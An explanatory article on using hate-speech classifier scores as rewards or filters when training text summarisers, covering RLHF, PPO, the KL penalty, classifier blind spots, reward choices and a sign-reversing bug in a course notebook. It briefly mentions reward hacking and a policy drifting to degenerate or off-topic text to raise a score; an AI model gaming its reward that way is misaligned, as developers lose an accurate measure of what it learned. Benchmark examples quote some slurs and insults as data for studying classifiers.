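# Hate-speech classifier scores as a reward or filter when training text summarisers

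## How a hate-speech score enters the training of a summariser

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main points. Modern summarisers are language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, following patterns learned largely from internet text, some of which is abusive. A summariser can therefore produce insults or copy a slur from the text it is summarising. A hate-speech classifier is a separate model that gives a text a numerical score, which estimates whether the text is hate speech. Developers can use the score to train the summariser to avoid hateful wording, or to filter out text that falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

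A widely taught example is the last lab of *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, an online course that Amazon Web Services built in 2023 with the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Students start with FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google that can already summarise everyday dialogues, and train it further using scores from a hate-speech classifier made by Meta.

### Learning to summarise from examples

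An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source text. An abstractive summariser writes its own sentences, so its summary can be nastier than the source. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) reports a full run of the course lab. In one of its printed examples, the model mentions rape in its summary of a couple's quarrel about smoking, before any training against the classifier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes summarisers trained on Reddit posts and warns that their summaries can be offensive or biased because the posts often are.

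Developers usually start training an abstractive summariser with supervised fine-tuning. They give the model a source text and a human-written summary, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make each next token of the summary more probable. The course uses the DialogSum dataset, whose training set has 12,460 dialogues with summaries. Stiennon and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning treats a serious mistake, such as a made-up fact, the same as a minor one, such as a slightly odd synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor human summaries in the data along with the good ones.

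### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. The model produces something, a number comes back, and training makes the outputs with high numbers more likely. For summaries the difficulty is where to get the number, because nobody has a formula for a good summary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets it from people. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, who reproduced the Reddit summariser, describe the usual procedure:

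1. Supervised fine-tuning produces a summariser good enough to start from.
2. Models write several summaries of the same text, people say which of two they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. The summariser, now called the policy, writes new summaries. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the scores rise.

The reward model in step 2 learns by maximising log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). Here x is the source text, y₁ the summary people preferred, y₂ the one they rejected, r the reward model's output, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. This objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same text.

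Step 3 does not use the reward model's number as it stands. The policy trains on a penalised reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

In this formula, y is the summary that the policy wrote for x, and r(x,y) is its score. π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that summary. The reference model is a frozen copy of the summariser from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm is natural, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. The second term is called the KL penalty because the average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

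*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set β to 0.1 for news summaries. Suppose training makes a summary ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.23 on the reward for that summary. The change increases the net reward only if it raises the score by more than 0.23.

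If training ran perfectly, it would end at a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), according to Ziegler and colleagues. This is the old summariser with its probabilities reweighted by the score, and a small β makes the reweighting extreme. Text that the old summariser would almost never have written stays rare unless its score is very high.

The penalty is there because a score can be trusted only on the kind of text it has been tested on. It also keeps the output varied and readable. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful text without the penalty, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

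*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm usually used to update the policy. The policy writes a batch of summaries, and PPO compares each summary's penalised reward with a running prediction of that reward. It makes summaries whose reward is above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, going over the same batch a few times before the policy writes a new one.

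PPO also uses clipping to discourage large changes to the model. Once the probability of a choice has moved by more than a set fraction (say 20%) in the direction that raises the training objective, moving it further does not raise the objective any more. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best run got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

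Clipping does not replace the KL penalty, because it measures each change against the policy at the start of the current update. Over a long run, many small changes can still take the policy far from the reference model. The KL penalty always measures the policy's distance from that model.

### Where a classifier's score can enter

The score can act before training, during it or after it.

Before training, a developer can score every example and drop the hateful ones so that the summariser doesn't learn from them. A developer can also select for high scores. In its worked example *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, Hugging Face kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because toxic prompts provoke toxic continuations and training has little to correct if the model never produces toxic text. Toxicity is a broader label than hate and covers rude or disrespectful language whether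 or not it attacks a group.

A score can also be used to pick the better output in a pair. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO with preferences from a toxicity classifier reduced the rate of toxic output from 0.23 to 0.11.

During training, the classifier's score for the policy's output can replace r(x,y), with the rest of the formula unchanged. The course lab does this, using the classifier's raw output for "not hate" as the reward. The score can also be just one part of the reward. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a model that rewrites toxic sentences, and its reward combines the estimated probability that the new sentence is non-toxic with a measure of how much of the original meaning survives. The lab's reward has no measure of meaning, so if the policy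 drifts towards pleasant sentences unrelated to the dialogue, only the KL penalty counteracts the drift.

After training, a developer can use the score to screen finished summaries. A filter discards a summary whose score crosses the threshold, or replaces it with another attempt. The developer can also have the model write several summaries and keep the one with the best score, a method that Stiennon and colleagues used to compare measures of summary quality. Screening leaves the model unchanged, but if the developer then fine-tunes the model on the summaries that passed, the score is being used to select training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this procedure as rejection sampling.

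The effect of a classifier error depends on where the score is used. In data selection, a false positive (a harmless text marked as hate) removes one training example out of thousands. In screening, it leaves one reader without a summary. In the reward, it trains the policy to avoid a way of writing in every summary it produces afterwards.

### A ready-made classifier in place of people's choices

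A hate-speech classifier can take the place of the reward model in RLHF because both take in text and output a number, but the two numbers measure different things. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of summaries of the same post, so its score reflects accuracy, coverage and wording together. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs by swapping the roles of the people in human-written summaries, and the larger of their two reward models scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. A hate-speech classifier is trained on single texts labelled hate or not hate, which gives it no basis for detecting swapped roles. It can give an excellent score to a summary that is wrong, empty or about something else.

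A hate-speech classifier is attractive because it costs less than human labelling. The comparisons for the Reddit summariser took thousands of hours of paid labelling, whereas anyone can download Meta's classifier. Fernando gives cost as the reason for using it, and Hugging Face chose it over a combination of several classifiers "for simplicity".

Ziegler and colleagues came close to directly comparing a classifier reward with one based on human preferences. They trained one model to continue passages of fiction cheerfully, using a reward from a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. They trained another on 5,000 human comparisons, in which people picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. Labellers preferred the second model's text in 77% of cases. The experiment concerned cheerfulness, not hate, and a classifier trained on shopping reviews is poorly suited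 to fiction. But a hate-speech classifier that was not trained on dialogue summaries is similarly mismatched to them.

AWS describes the lab as "RLHF", but the term fits only loosely. Huang and colleagues define RLHF by a reward model trained on human preferences, and a lesson in another DeepLearning.AI course, *how does rlhf work*, begins with a dataset of labellers' preferences. The lab has no such dataset. The developer of one public model built on the same idea, *Flan-T5 (base-sized) Dialogue Summarization with reduced toxicity using RLAIF*, calls the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback instead. Hugging Face's description of the score as a useful signal "in addition to human feedback" seems about right.

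The looser use of "RLHF" has some support. Lambert notes that people now apply the term to several overlapping methods, and his own account of the RLHF set-up allows "any other classification model" to supply the reward. Human judgement also enters through the labels used to train the classifier. But nobody judged a summary in the lab's training process, so evidence that people prefer the output of RLHF summarisers is not evidence about the lab's method.

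### How the recipe took shape

Learned rewards for summaries came first. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 60,000 human comparisons. The resulting models, which they called "smart copiers", copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Their labellers liked this, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check. A year later Stiennon and colleagues used larger models and trained and monitored their labellers much more closely. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

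Hugging Face's example, which *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) dates to 2023, kept the PPO loop and the KL penalty and used Meta's classifier in the reward. The models continued snippets of 10 to 15 tokens rather than writing summaries.

Barth (2023) announced the AWS course on 28 June 2023. Its lab returned to summarisation, using the same classifier, library and kind of reward. The exercise is small, training only 1.4% of the parameters in a version of FLAN-T5 that has about 250 million. The run Fernando published stops after ten batches of 16 dialogues.

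Lambert describes how large developers now train their models in many stages, of which RLHF is only one. The classifier recipe is still used in teaching and as a test bed. *A Snapshot of Influence*, *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) and *RL-IF* (October 2026) all report experiments that use the same Meta classifier as the reward for text continuation and a different classifier to measure the result. The reason given in *RL-IF* for using a different classifier is to guard against reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

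### The argument for using the score

The case for the recipe runs from a better score to less harmful summaries, and it needs five premises.

1. What the classifier calls hate is the harm that the developer wants to prevent. A summary that politely accuses the wrong person of theft does harm too, and contains no hate speech.
2. The score of a summary reflects what the summary says. The lab gives the classifier the dialogue and the summary joined together, so the premise is not trivially true even there.
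3. Training that improves the score reduces harm as people judge it. The score and the readers have to move together, on text that the policy has changed in order to raise the score.
4. This holds as training pushes harder. A score may be a good guide for the first small changes to a summariser and a poor one after thousands of updates.
5. The developer loses little harmless text along the way, whether to a filter that discards it or to a policy that has learned to steer clear of it.

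A developer who uses the score as a reward needs all five premises to hold, but one who only screens finished summaries doesn't need the third and fourth, because screening doesn't train the summariser.

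## What the classifier counts as hate and which harms it leaves out

The first premise is that hate, as scored by the classifier, is the harm the developer wants to prevent. Toxicity is often used as a proxy for both. People can label hate and toxicity by reading a text because both are qualities of the text. Harm, however, happens to somebody, such as the reader or a person the summary describes, and it can depend on facts that are not in the text.

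Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning from the Worst* how they built the classifier that the course lab uses. They define hate as "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", such as ethnic origin, religion, gender and sexual orientation. A text counts as hate only if it is abusive and attacks people for something they share as a group.

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit for scoring online comments. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of a discussion. By these definitions, swearing at a stranger over a parking space is toxic but not hateful. Jigsaw deliberately chose the word "toxicity" over "hate speech". The definition suits comment sections, where publishers worry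 about driving people away, but it fits summaries less well because their readers aren't taking part in a discussion.

### How Vidgen and colleagues built the classifier

Vidgen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a general language model with about 125 million parameters, to classify texts as hate or not hate. They trained the first version on 11 published English datasets with 468,928 entries, 22% of them labelled hateful or toxic.

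Annotators then spent four rounds trying to make the model misclassify text. They typed texts into a website that immediately showed whether the current model had classified them correctly. Other annotators checked the entries it had misclassified, and experts settled the doubtful ones. The team then trained a new model on the enlarged dataset before starting the next round. Twenty trained annotators took part, half of them only for the last four weeks.

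In round 1 the annotators wrote whatever entries they liked. For round 2 they got a list of tricks known from earlier research, such as misspelling a slur or phrasing a hateful claim as a rhetorical question. From round 2 on, half the entries were existing entries with a small edit that reversed the correct label, for instance changing the target from black people to the local council. In rounds 3 and 4 the annotators took inspiration from real hateful websites, and in round 4 each of them focused on one target group. The four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

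The released model, which has "r4-target" in its name, was trained on the 11 older datasets and rounds 1 to 3, but not on the 10,152 entries of round 4. Its model card, Hugging Face's *LFTW R4 Target*, does not list the training rounds, but it links to the paper, which uses "target" to mean the model that annotators were trying to fool in a given round.

Training also weighted the rounds differently, counting each training entry from round 1 five times, each one from round 2 a hundred times, and each one from round 3 once. Since 80% of each round's entries went into training, round 2 supplied roughly 60% of the examples the released classifier was trained on.

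The definition of hate applied only to the new entries. The older datasets already had their own labels, some of them for toxicity. The classifier therefore learned a mix of definitions, and readers can't predict how it will score a particular text from the written definition alone.

### How often the classifier is wrong

In round 4, 27.7% of entries fooled the classifier. It missed 31.7% of the hateful entries and flagged 23.7% of the harmless ones. (The paper's prose swaps these two figures, but the results for each type of hate add up only if the table is right.) The errors fell unevenly across the types of hate:

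| Type of hate | What it covers | Entries in round 4 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for hateful entities | Praising or justifying hateful groups, people or events | 62 | 49.2% |
| Animosity | Implicit or subtle abuse of a group | 1,475 | 44.5% |
| Derogation | Openly insulting or demeaning a group | 3,127 | 26.9% |
| Dehumanisation | Treating people as less than human | 330 | 21.1% |
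| Threatening language | Intending or encouraging harm to a group | 82 | 18.3% |

The earlier models had the same weakness. Across rounds 2 to 4, the model in use misclassified veiled animosity 46.4% of the time and threats 18.2% of the time. Summaries tend to be written in a neutral tone, so one that is hostile to a group is more likely to contain insinuations than threats, and the score is least reliable on insinuations.

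The classifier's macro F1 was about 76 out of 100 on the held-out test entries from round 4. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms for each label and gives both labels equal weight. The classifier should make fewer errors on ordinary text, because the people who wrote these entries were paid to find its weak points. Some of its errors may also reflect disagreement about the correct label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4.

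Meta's classifier did much better on a separate test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), getting 95% of cases right, with similar results on hateful and harmless ones. *HateCheck* tests 29 specific abilities, such as recognising a threat or telling a slur from the same word used innocently, using 3,728 short cases that each have a clear right answer. Perspective got 77% of all cases right, but only 48% of the harmless ones.

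Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is meant to detect hateful comments about someone's identity. The 48% is therefore a fair measure of Perspective's hate detection, at least as it stood in December 2020, even though Vidgen and colleagues describe the model in this comparison as a toxicity classifier.

The 95% is harder to interpret. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the tricks in round 2 exploit much the same weaknesses as HateCheck does, and round 2 dominated the training. Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem also worked on both HateCheck and the classifier. The result is good evidence that the classifier had learned the known tricks, but round 4 is better evidence of how it handles new ones.

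Independent results are closer to the round 4 figure. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on 7,838 texts about identity groups, written by six language models. Its macro F1 was 82.5 overall, 71.0 on text from GPT-4 and 66.0 on a comparison set of human comments. The score dropped on GPT-4 partly because 53% of that model's harmless texts contained swearing. The texts were short statements written on request, so the figures don't apply directly to summaries.

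### Five hard cases

The first premise can fail because the classifier makes mistakes. It can also fail when the classifier applies its definition perfectly, if that definition leaves out something harmful or includes something harmless. Both happen in cases that could easily arise in summarisation.

Suppose a woman tells her manager that a colleague called immigrants scum. A useful summary has to mention the remark. Reporting it in order to complain about it does not count as hate under Vidgen and colleagues' guidelines or HateCheck's, but Perspective classified only 15.6% of HateCheck's quotation cases correctly.

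Larger models have reduced this problem but not removed it. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models from Chinese developers on HateCheck in September 2026. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 quotations. In its explanations, it identified the text as quoting someone but still objected to the quoted words.

Counter-speech can also answer hate without quoting it in full, as in HateCheck's "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting". Perspective classified 18.4% of these cases correctly, and only 3.8% of cases of negated hate, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die. Meta's classifier probably does far better, since it was trained on many examples of counter-speech and scored 93% on harmless cases overall. When a classifier mistakes counter-speech for hate, the summariser earns a better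 score by leaving out the objection, and readers don't learn that somebody objected.

Vidgen and colleagues include the insult "you are a complete joke and no-one respects you, loser" in their list of harmless examples. It is harmless only in the sense that it attacks an individual rather than a group, and it is plainly toxic under Perspective's definition.

The omission of personal insults may be the definition's largest gap for dialogue summaries. The lab's dialogues are everyday conversations between individuals, so a nasty summary is more likely to call someone a pathetic liar than to attack their religion. A classifier that followed the guidelines exactly would let that summary through.

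The real classifier may not follow them exactly, because some of its older training data carried toxicity labels. Current language models also label some general abuse as hate. All four models in Wang and Song's test got the same 26 cases wrong, and 24 of those were abuse of individuals or of targets outside the protected groups, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck's definition makes calling these hate an error, but a developer who wants polite summaries might welcome it.

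The guidelines exclude abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals, although the definition mentions gender, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, so a summary that called all men animals would not count as hate. Shen and colleagues follow a United Nations definition that covers attacks on anyone because of their identity, and their list of groups includes straight people. HateCheck treats "Artists are parasites to our society" as not hateful because a profession is not a protected group.

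Small differences in such lists can change results. Wang and Song repeated their test after adding HateCheck's definition, which lists national origin but not immigration status, to the instructions. One model, Hy4 Preview, then missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught before. Its output gave the reason that immigrants were not on the list.

Vidgen and colleagues' examples of hate include a politely worded stereotype, "Aren't all X penny pinching, after all?", where X stands for a group. The definition covers this harm, but the miss rate for animosity suggests that it is hard to detect.

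Commercial services have the same difficulty. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of them in 2024 on ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written implicit hate, such as the statement that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service 51.9%.

Part of that loss comes from where the threshold is set. Given one hateful and one harmless text from the dataset, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A filter with a badly placed threshold discards that information, whereas a reward uses the score itself and can keep some of it. A polite stereotype could therefore pass a filter and still lower a reward slightly.

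### Disagreement between hate detectors

Good detectors can differ on what counts as hate, so a developer's choice of detector matters. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences, each combining a group with a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. The systems included Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general language models such as GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service.

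The systems' scores differed widely for groups that people disagree about protecting. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored an average of 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's. Every system's average for the most severe slur against black people was at least 0.8.

These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement. A score of 0.6 may mean different things in different systems, and two systems that score a text differently can still classify it the same way if each has its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes also treat Perspective's toxicity score as a hate score.

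Different scales can't explain all of the disagreement between systems, though. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur in sentences like "All [slur] are great people" as harmful whatever the rest of the sentence said, while other systems went by the friendly sentiment. Both readings are defensible, but they would train a summariser to handle a speaker's affectionate use of a slur differently.

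The language models in that study date from 2024. The four that Wang and Song tested scored between 95.3% and 96.6% on HateCheck, averaging their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases. These similar scores don't show that the models agree on contested cases, because Röttger and colleagues left out of HateCheck types of text, such as jokes, on which people disagree about what is hateful. Newer models do well where the answer is clear, but they can still share blind spots on particular groups. Two of the four missed hate against women more often than hate in the same sentences about other groups. *xList-Hate* (2026) reports that detectors built on language models do not apply a single, stable notion of hate speech.

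A developer who chooses a classifier for training a summariser therefore also chooses its definition of hate. Someone who downloads Meta's model because it is free and popular adopts its list of protected groups and its treatment of insults, even if they haven't read the guidelines.

### Harms that need no hateful words

Some summaries are harmful but fall outside every definition of hate or toxicity. The clearest case is false claims about people, which have already reached the public.

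In late 2024, phone users read in Apple's automatic summaries that Luigi Mangione, then a murder suspect, had shot himself and that Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested. Both claims were false. The summaries attributed the first to BBC News and the second to *The New York Times*, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apple Intelligence* page. The software developer Willison (2024) notes that the Netanyahu headline was about an arrest warrant. After news organisations complained, Apple switched off its summaries of news notifications, and it later restored them in a test version of iOS 26, as Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* reports.

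A summary can make a false claim about someone without using hateful language. "Netanyahu arrested" is civil, and would be a good summary if the arrest had taken place. The same sort of error in a dialogue summary could turn "Anna asked whether Ben took the money" into "Ben took the money", which adds nothing hateful for the classifier to detect.

Summaries can introduce stereotypes just as subtly. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports an audit of the model that writes Apple's summaries, using 70,000 workplace scenarios with an ambiguous pronoun. For example, a message might mention a doctor and a nurse and then say that "she" was late. The summary assigned the pronoun to one profession in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. Random guessing would have given 50% if each message allowed one stereotyped and one unstereotyped reading.

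In another 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, usually a stereotyped one. A Google model a third of its size did so 6% of the time, so a small model need not make this error as often.

The audit also found that, across 200 generated news stories, the summary gave the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when the person was black, and over 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. AppleInsider points out that the investigators wrote the test messages to be ambiguous and ran them through developer tools. Ordinary notifications would probably give the model fewer chances to guess. It would be an error for a hate-speech classifier to give "the nurse said she was late" a poor score, because the sentence attacks nobody.

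The classifier has learned to separate hate from all other text, so it doesn't detect harms that involve no hate, such as exposing private information. A summary of a family chat might put someone's diagnosis in the first line, where a colleague glancing at the phone can read it, and every word may be accurate and kind. Dangerous instructions can be just as polite, and a long discussion of how to make a poison becomes more usable when a summariser reduces it to five clear steps. A summary can also do harm by omission, for example by keeping the dose of a medicine and dropping the warning about alcohol.

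### How far classifiers with many categories close the gap

All five commercial services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit return separate scores for several kinds of content, so developers no longer have to rely on a single hate score. Perspective's categories include insults, threats and sexually explicit language. The service will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's and Mistral's services score harassment as well as hate. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from 2024, covers more harms, with 14 categories that include privacy, defamation and weapons capable of mass harm.

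These categories help most when the harm is visible in the summary. A harassment score can flag the summary that calls Tom a pathetic liar, which falls outside the definition of hate. A classifier trained on dangerous instructions can recognise the five steps for making a poison, and a classifier can also detect a phone number or home address. It is harder to decide whether a diagnosis counts as a leak, because that depends on who will read the summary and what they already know.

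Detecting a false accusation in a summary requires comparing the summary with the source text. Llama Guard's defamation category is meant for false statements that damage someone's reputation, but a classifier that reads only "Ben took the money" can't detect that Anna was merely asking. Giving it the dialogue as well is not enough unless it has learned to check one text against the other. A developer has to add this faithfulness test separately, and it is also needed to catch the missing warning about alcohol.

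Even a perfect faithfulness check would miss some stereotyping. A summary that mentions a Hispanic man's ethnicity may be accurate, and so may one that leaves out a white man's. The unfairness AI Forensics measured is the difference in how often summaries mentioned ethnicity, 53% of the time for white people and over 80% for Hispanic people. This difference appears only across many summaries, so a classifier that scores them one at a time cannot detect it, however many categories it has.

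Using several scores also means deciding explicitly how to weigh different harms. Reinforcement learning needs one number for each summary, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give a small risk of hate relative to a small risk of exposing someone's address. Hartmann and colleagues faced a similar problem in their audit and took the highest score among the relevant categories. If a developer did that with a reward, it would depend only on the worst category in each summary, and improvements in the others would not change it.

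## Turning the score into a reward

Meta's classifier outputs two logits for every text, one for "not hate" and one for "hate", but the reward has to be a single number. A developer can convert the logits into a reward in several ways, and the choice affects what the summariser learns even though the classifier stays the same.

### From logits to probabilities

The course lab tests the classifier on two made-up sentences in the style of its summaries. In the mild one, a speaker tells Tommy "that he didn't like the movie". In the insulting one, the speaker tells him "that the movie was terrible, dumb and stupid". In Fernando's printed output, the mild sentence has logits of 3.11 for "not hate" and −2.49 for "hate", and the insulting sentence has −0.69 and 0.37.

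A function called softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes both numbers positive, and then divides each by their sum. With n for the "not hate" logit and h for the "hate" logit, this gives:

P(hate) = e^h / (e^n + e^h) = 1 / (1 + e^(n − h))

For the mild sentence, n − h is 5.60 and e^5.60 is about 271, so the probability of hate is 1/272, or 0.004. For the insulting sentence, n − h is −1.06 and e^−1.06 is about 0.345, so the probability is 1/1.345, or 0.74.

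Under Vidgen and colleagues' definition of hate, a hate probability of 0.74 for a remark about a film is a mistake, because a film is not a group of people. But the classifier is not consistently strict about rudeness. In the course's online forum, the learner who started the thread *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior* gave the classifier the sentence "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta," which received a hate probability of 0.0003. The low score is correct under the definition, since the threat is against one person, but it means the classifier scores a death threat as safer than a mild remark about a film.

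The course video uses a different toxic example, which begins "You are". According to *Potential Review Needed for Notebook Lab 3*, another thread in the forum, that sentence gets a "not hate" logit of 4.70. The notebook prints this under the heading "reward (low)", although it is well above the mild film sentence's 3.11.

### Three candidate rewards

Hugging Face tried three rewards when it trained models to continue text: the probability of the harmless class, the logarithm of the toxicity score, and the raw logit of the harmless class. Training converged most smoothly with the raw logit, and the lab uses the same reward. Hugging Face gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't explain the result.

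The likely reason is that raw logits are more spread out. Most summaries of everyday conversations are far from hateful, so their probabilities cluster just below 1, and the rewards PPO receives differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. Their logits can differ by whole points.

The table compares the rewards for the two film sentences and the threat to Roberta. Its logarithm column uses the probability of "not hate".

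| Sentence | Probability of "not hate" | Logarithm of that probability | Raw "not hate" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to the film | 0.2565 | −1.361 | −0.69 |
| Mild remark about the film | 0.9963 | −0.004 | 3.11 |
| Threat to Roberta | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 4.31 |

All three rewards rank the sentences the same way, but the gaps between them differ. With the raw logit, replacing the insult with the mild remark gains 3.81 points, and replacing the mild remark with the threat gains another 1.19, nearly a third as much. With the probability or its logarithm, the second replacement gains less than 1% of what the first does. A developer can't fix this by changing β, the strength of the KL penalty, because β scales both gaps equally.

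The reward also depends on which class's probability you take the logarithm of. Hugging Face took the logarithm of the toxicity score, which must be negated to serve as a reward. The resulting reward is 0.30 for the insult, 5.61 for the mild remark and 7.96 for the threat. It keeps growing as the toxicity score approaches 0, much as the raw logit does, whereas the logarithm of the "not hate" probability levels off at 0.

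Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give a theoretical argument for the version that levels off. They show that it is the right reward for a yes-or-no classifier if the goal is to sample from the old model's outputs, given that they are good. Perfect training multiplies a summary's old probability by exp(r/β), so with this reward and β at 1 the multiplier is P(not hate). The result is the same mix of summaries as if a filter threw out each of the old model's summaries with a probability equal to its P(hate).

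Wang and colleagues also work out how training on the raw logit affects text that is already good. Suppose one output has a 99% chance of being good and another has a 99.9% chance. With β at 1, training on the logit multiplies the odds of getting the better output over the other by 10, while training on the logarithm multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such outputs apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

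Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. Their reward models learned from people's preferences, so they first subtracted the reward of a reference answer, such as "I can't answer that", and then applied the logarithm. This gave better results than the raw reward for the same amount of drift from the original model. The study didn't use a hate-speech classifier, and Hugging Face's remark is about how smoothly training ran, not how good the text was, so both findings can be true. When nearly every summary is already harmless, the logarithm gives PPO little to learn from, but little further training for harmlessness is needed.

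### The part of the logit that says nothing about hate

Another weakness of the raw logit is that it can differ between summaries with the same hate probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. A summary with logits of 3.1 and −2.5 and a summary with logits of 4.1 and −1.5 both have a difference of 5.6, and so a hate probability of 0.004, but the lab's reward would be one point higher for the second.

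Classifier training does little to prevent such shifts, because it normally adjusts the logits only through the probabilities they produce. The shifts in the lab notebook and the forum threads are modest, though. Across seven printed pairs of logits, the midpoint of each pair lies between −0.17 and 0.32, so the shifts account for at most half a point of reward.

Half a point can matter when comparing similar texts. In the forum thread about the threat to Roberta, "I hate you" has a "not hate" logit of 4.71, while "I do not hate you" has 4.62. About three quarters of that gap comes from the midpoint, which does not affect the probability of hate.

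Using n − h as the reward would cancel the shared shift, but this difference also has no upper limit, so the summariser could keep increasing its reward by making harmless text more typical of what the classifier labels "not hate". The logarithm of P(not hate) avoids both problems.

### A coding fault that can reverse the reward

Fernando's published notebook has a fault in how it selects the "not hate" logit. Early on, the code runs the classifier directly and gets the two logits in a fixed order, with "not hate" in position 0, the first place in a Python list. It stores that position in a variable. The training loop runs the classifier through a Hugging Face tool called a pipeline, which returns a list of labels with their scores, and uses whichever score is in position 0 as the reward.

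The notebook's output confirms that the pipeline puts the highest score first. The list starts with "nothate" at 3.11 for the mild sentence, but with "hate" at 0.37 for the insulting one, followed by "nothate" at −0.69. The training loop would therefore give the insulting sentence a reward of +0.37 instead of −0.69.

The faulty reward is in effect the larger of the two logits. When one logit is high the other is usually low, so the reward is smallest when the classifier is close to undecided and grows with its confidence in either direction. *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*, a learner's report of the fault, includes a text that scored 2.82 for "hate" and −3.16 for "not hate". With correct code, the reward for this text would be 6.27 points lower than for the mild film sentence. With the faulty code, it would be only 0.30 lower, and 2.44 higher than for the insult to the film. Training could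 then push a summariser that already writes insults towards more obvious hate.

The order of the list depends on an option called top_k, which the lab's code sets. SemanticDiff's *Adding `top_k` argument to `text-classification` pipeline* records the change that added this option to Hugging Face's software. The pipeline sorts its results whenever a program uses top_k, and leaves them unsorted by default so that older programs keep working.

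Other published examples avoid the problem. Hugging Face's detoxification code reads the logits directly, where the order is fixed. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* uses a pipeline to reward cheerful text, but looks up the score by its label, "POSITIVE". The lab picked a score from the pipeline's sorted list by its position, but that position was correct only for reading the logits directly. Its tests couldn't reveal the mistake because they calculated the rewards for the two film sentences directly from the logits. Running the insulting sentence through the training loop's code would have exposed it.

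The fault probably made little difference in the lab. As one participant in the forum thread pointed out, almost all of the lab's texts are harmless, so "nothate" normally comes first. Fernando's figures support this. Before training, the hate probabilities of 11 test texts averaged 0.03, so no single text could have scored above 0.33, and "hate" comes first only above 0.5. The fault therefore probably doesn't explain the rise in toxicity that Chris, in *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, and other learners found after training.

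The fault is more dangerous for anyone who reuses the code on other data. On toxic prompts like Hugging Face's, it would reverse the reward for the outputs that training is supposed to correct.

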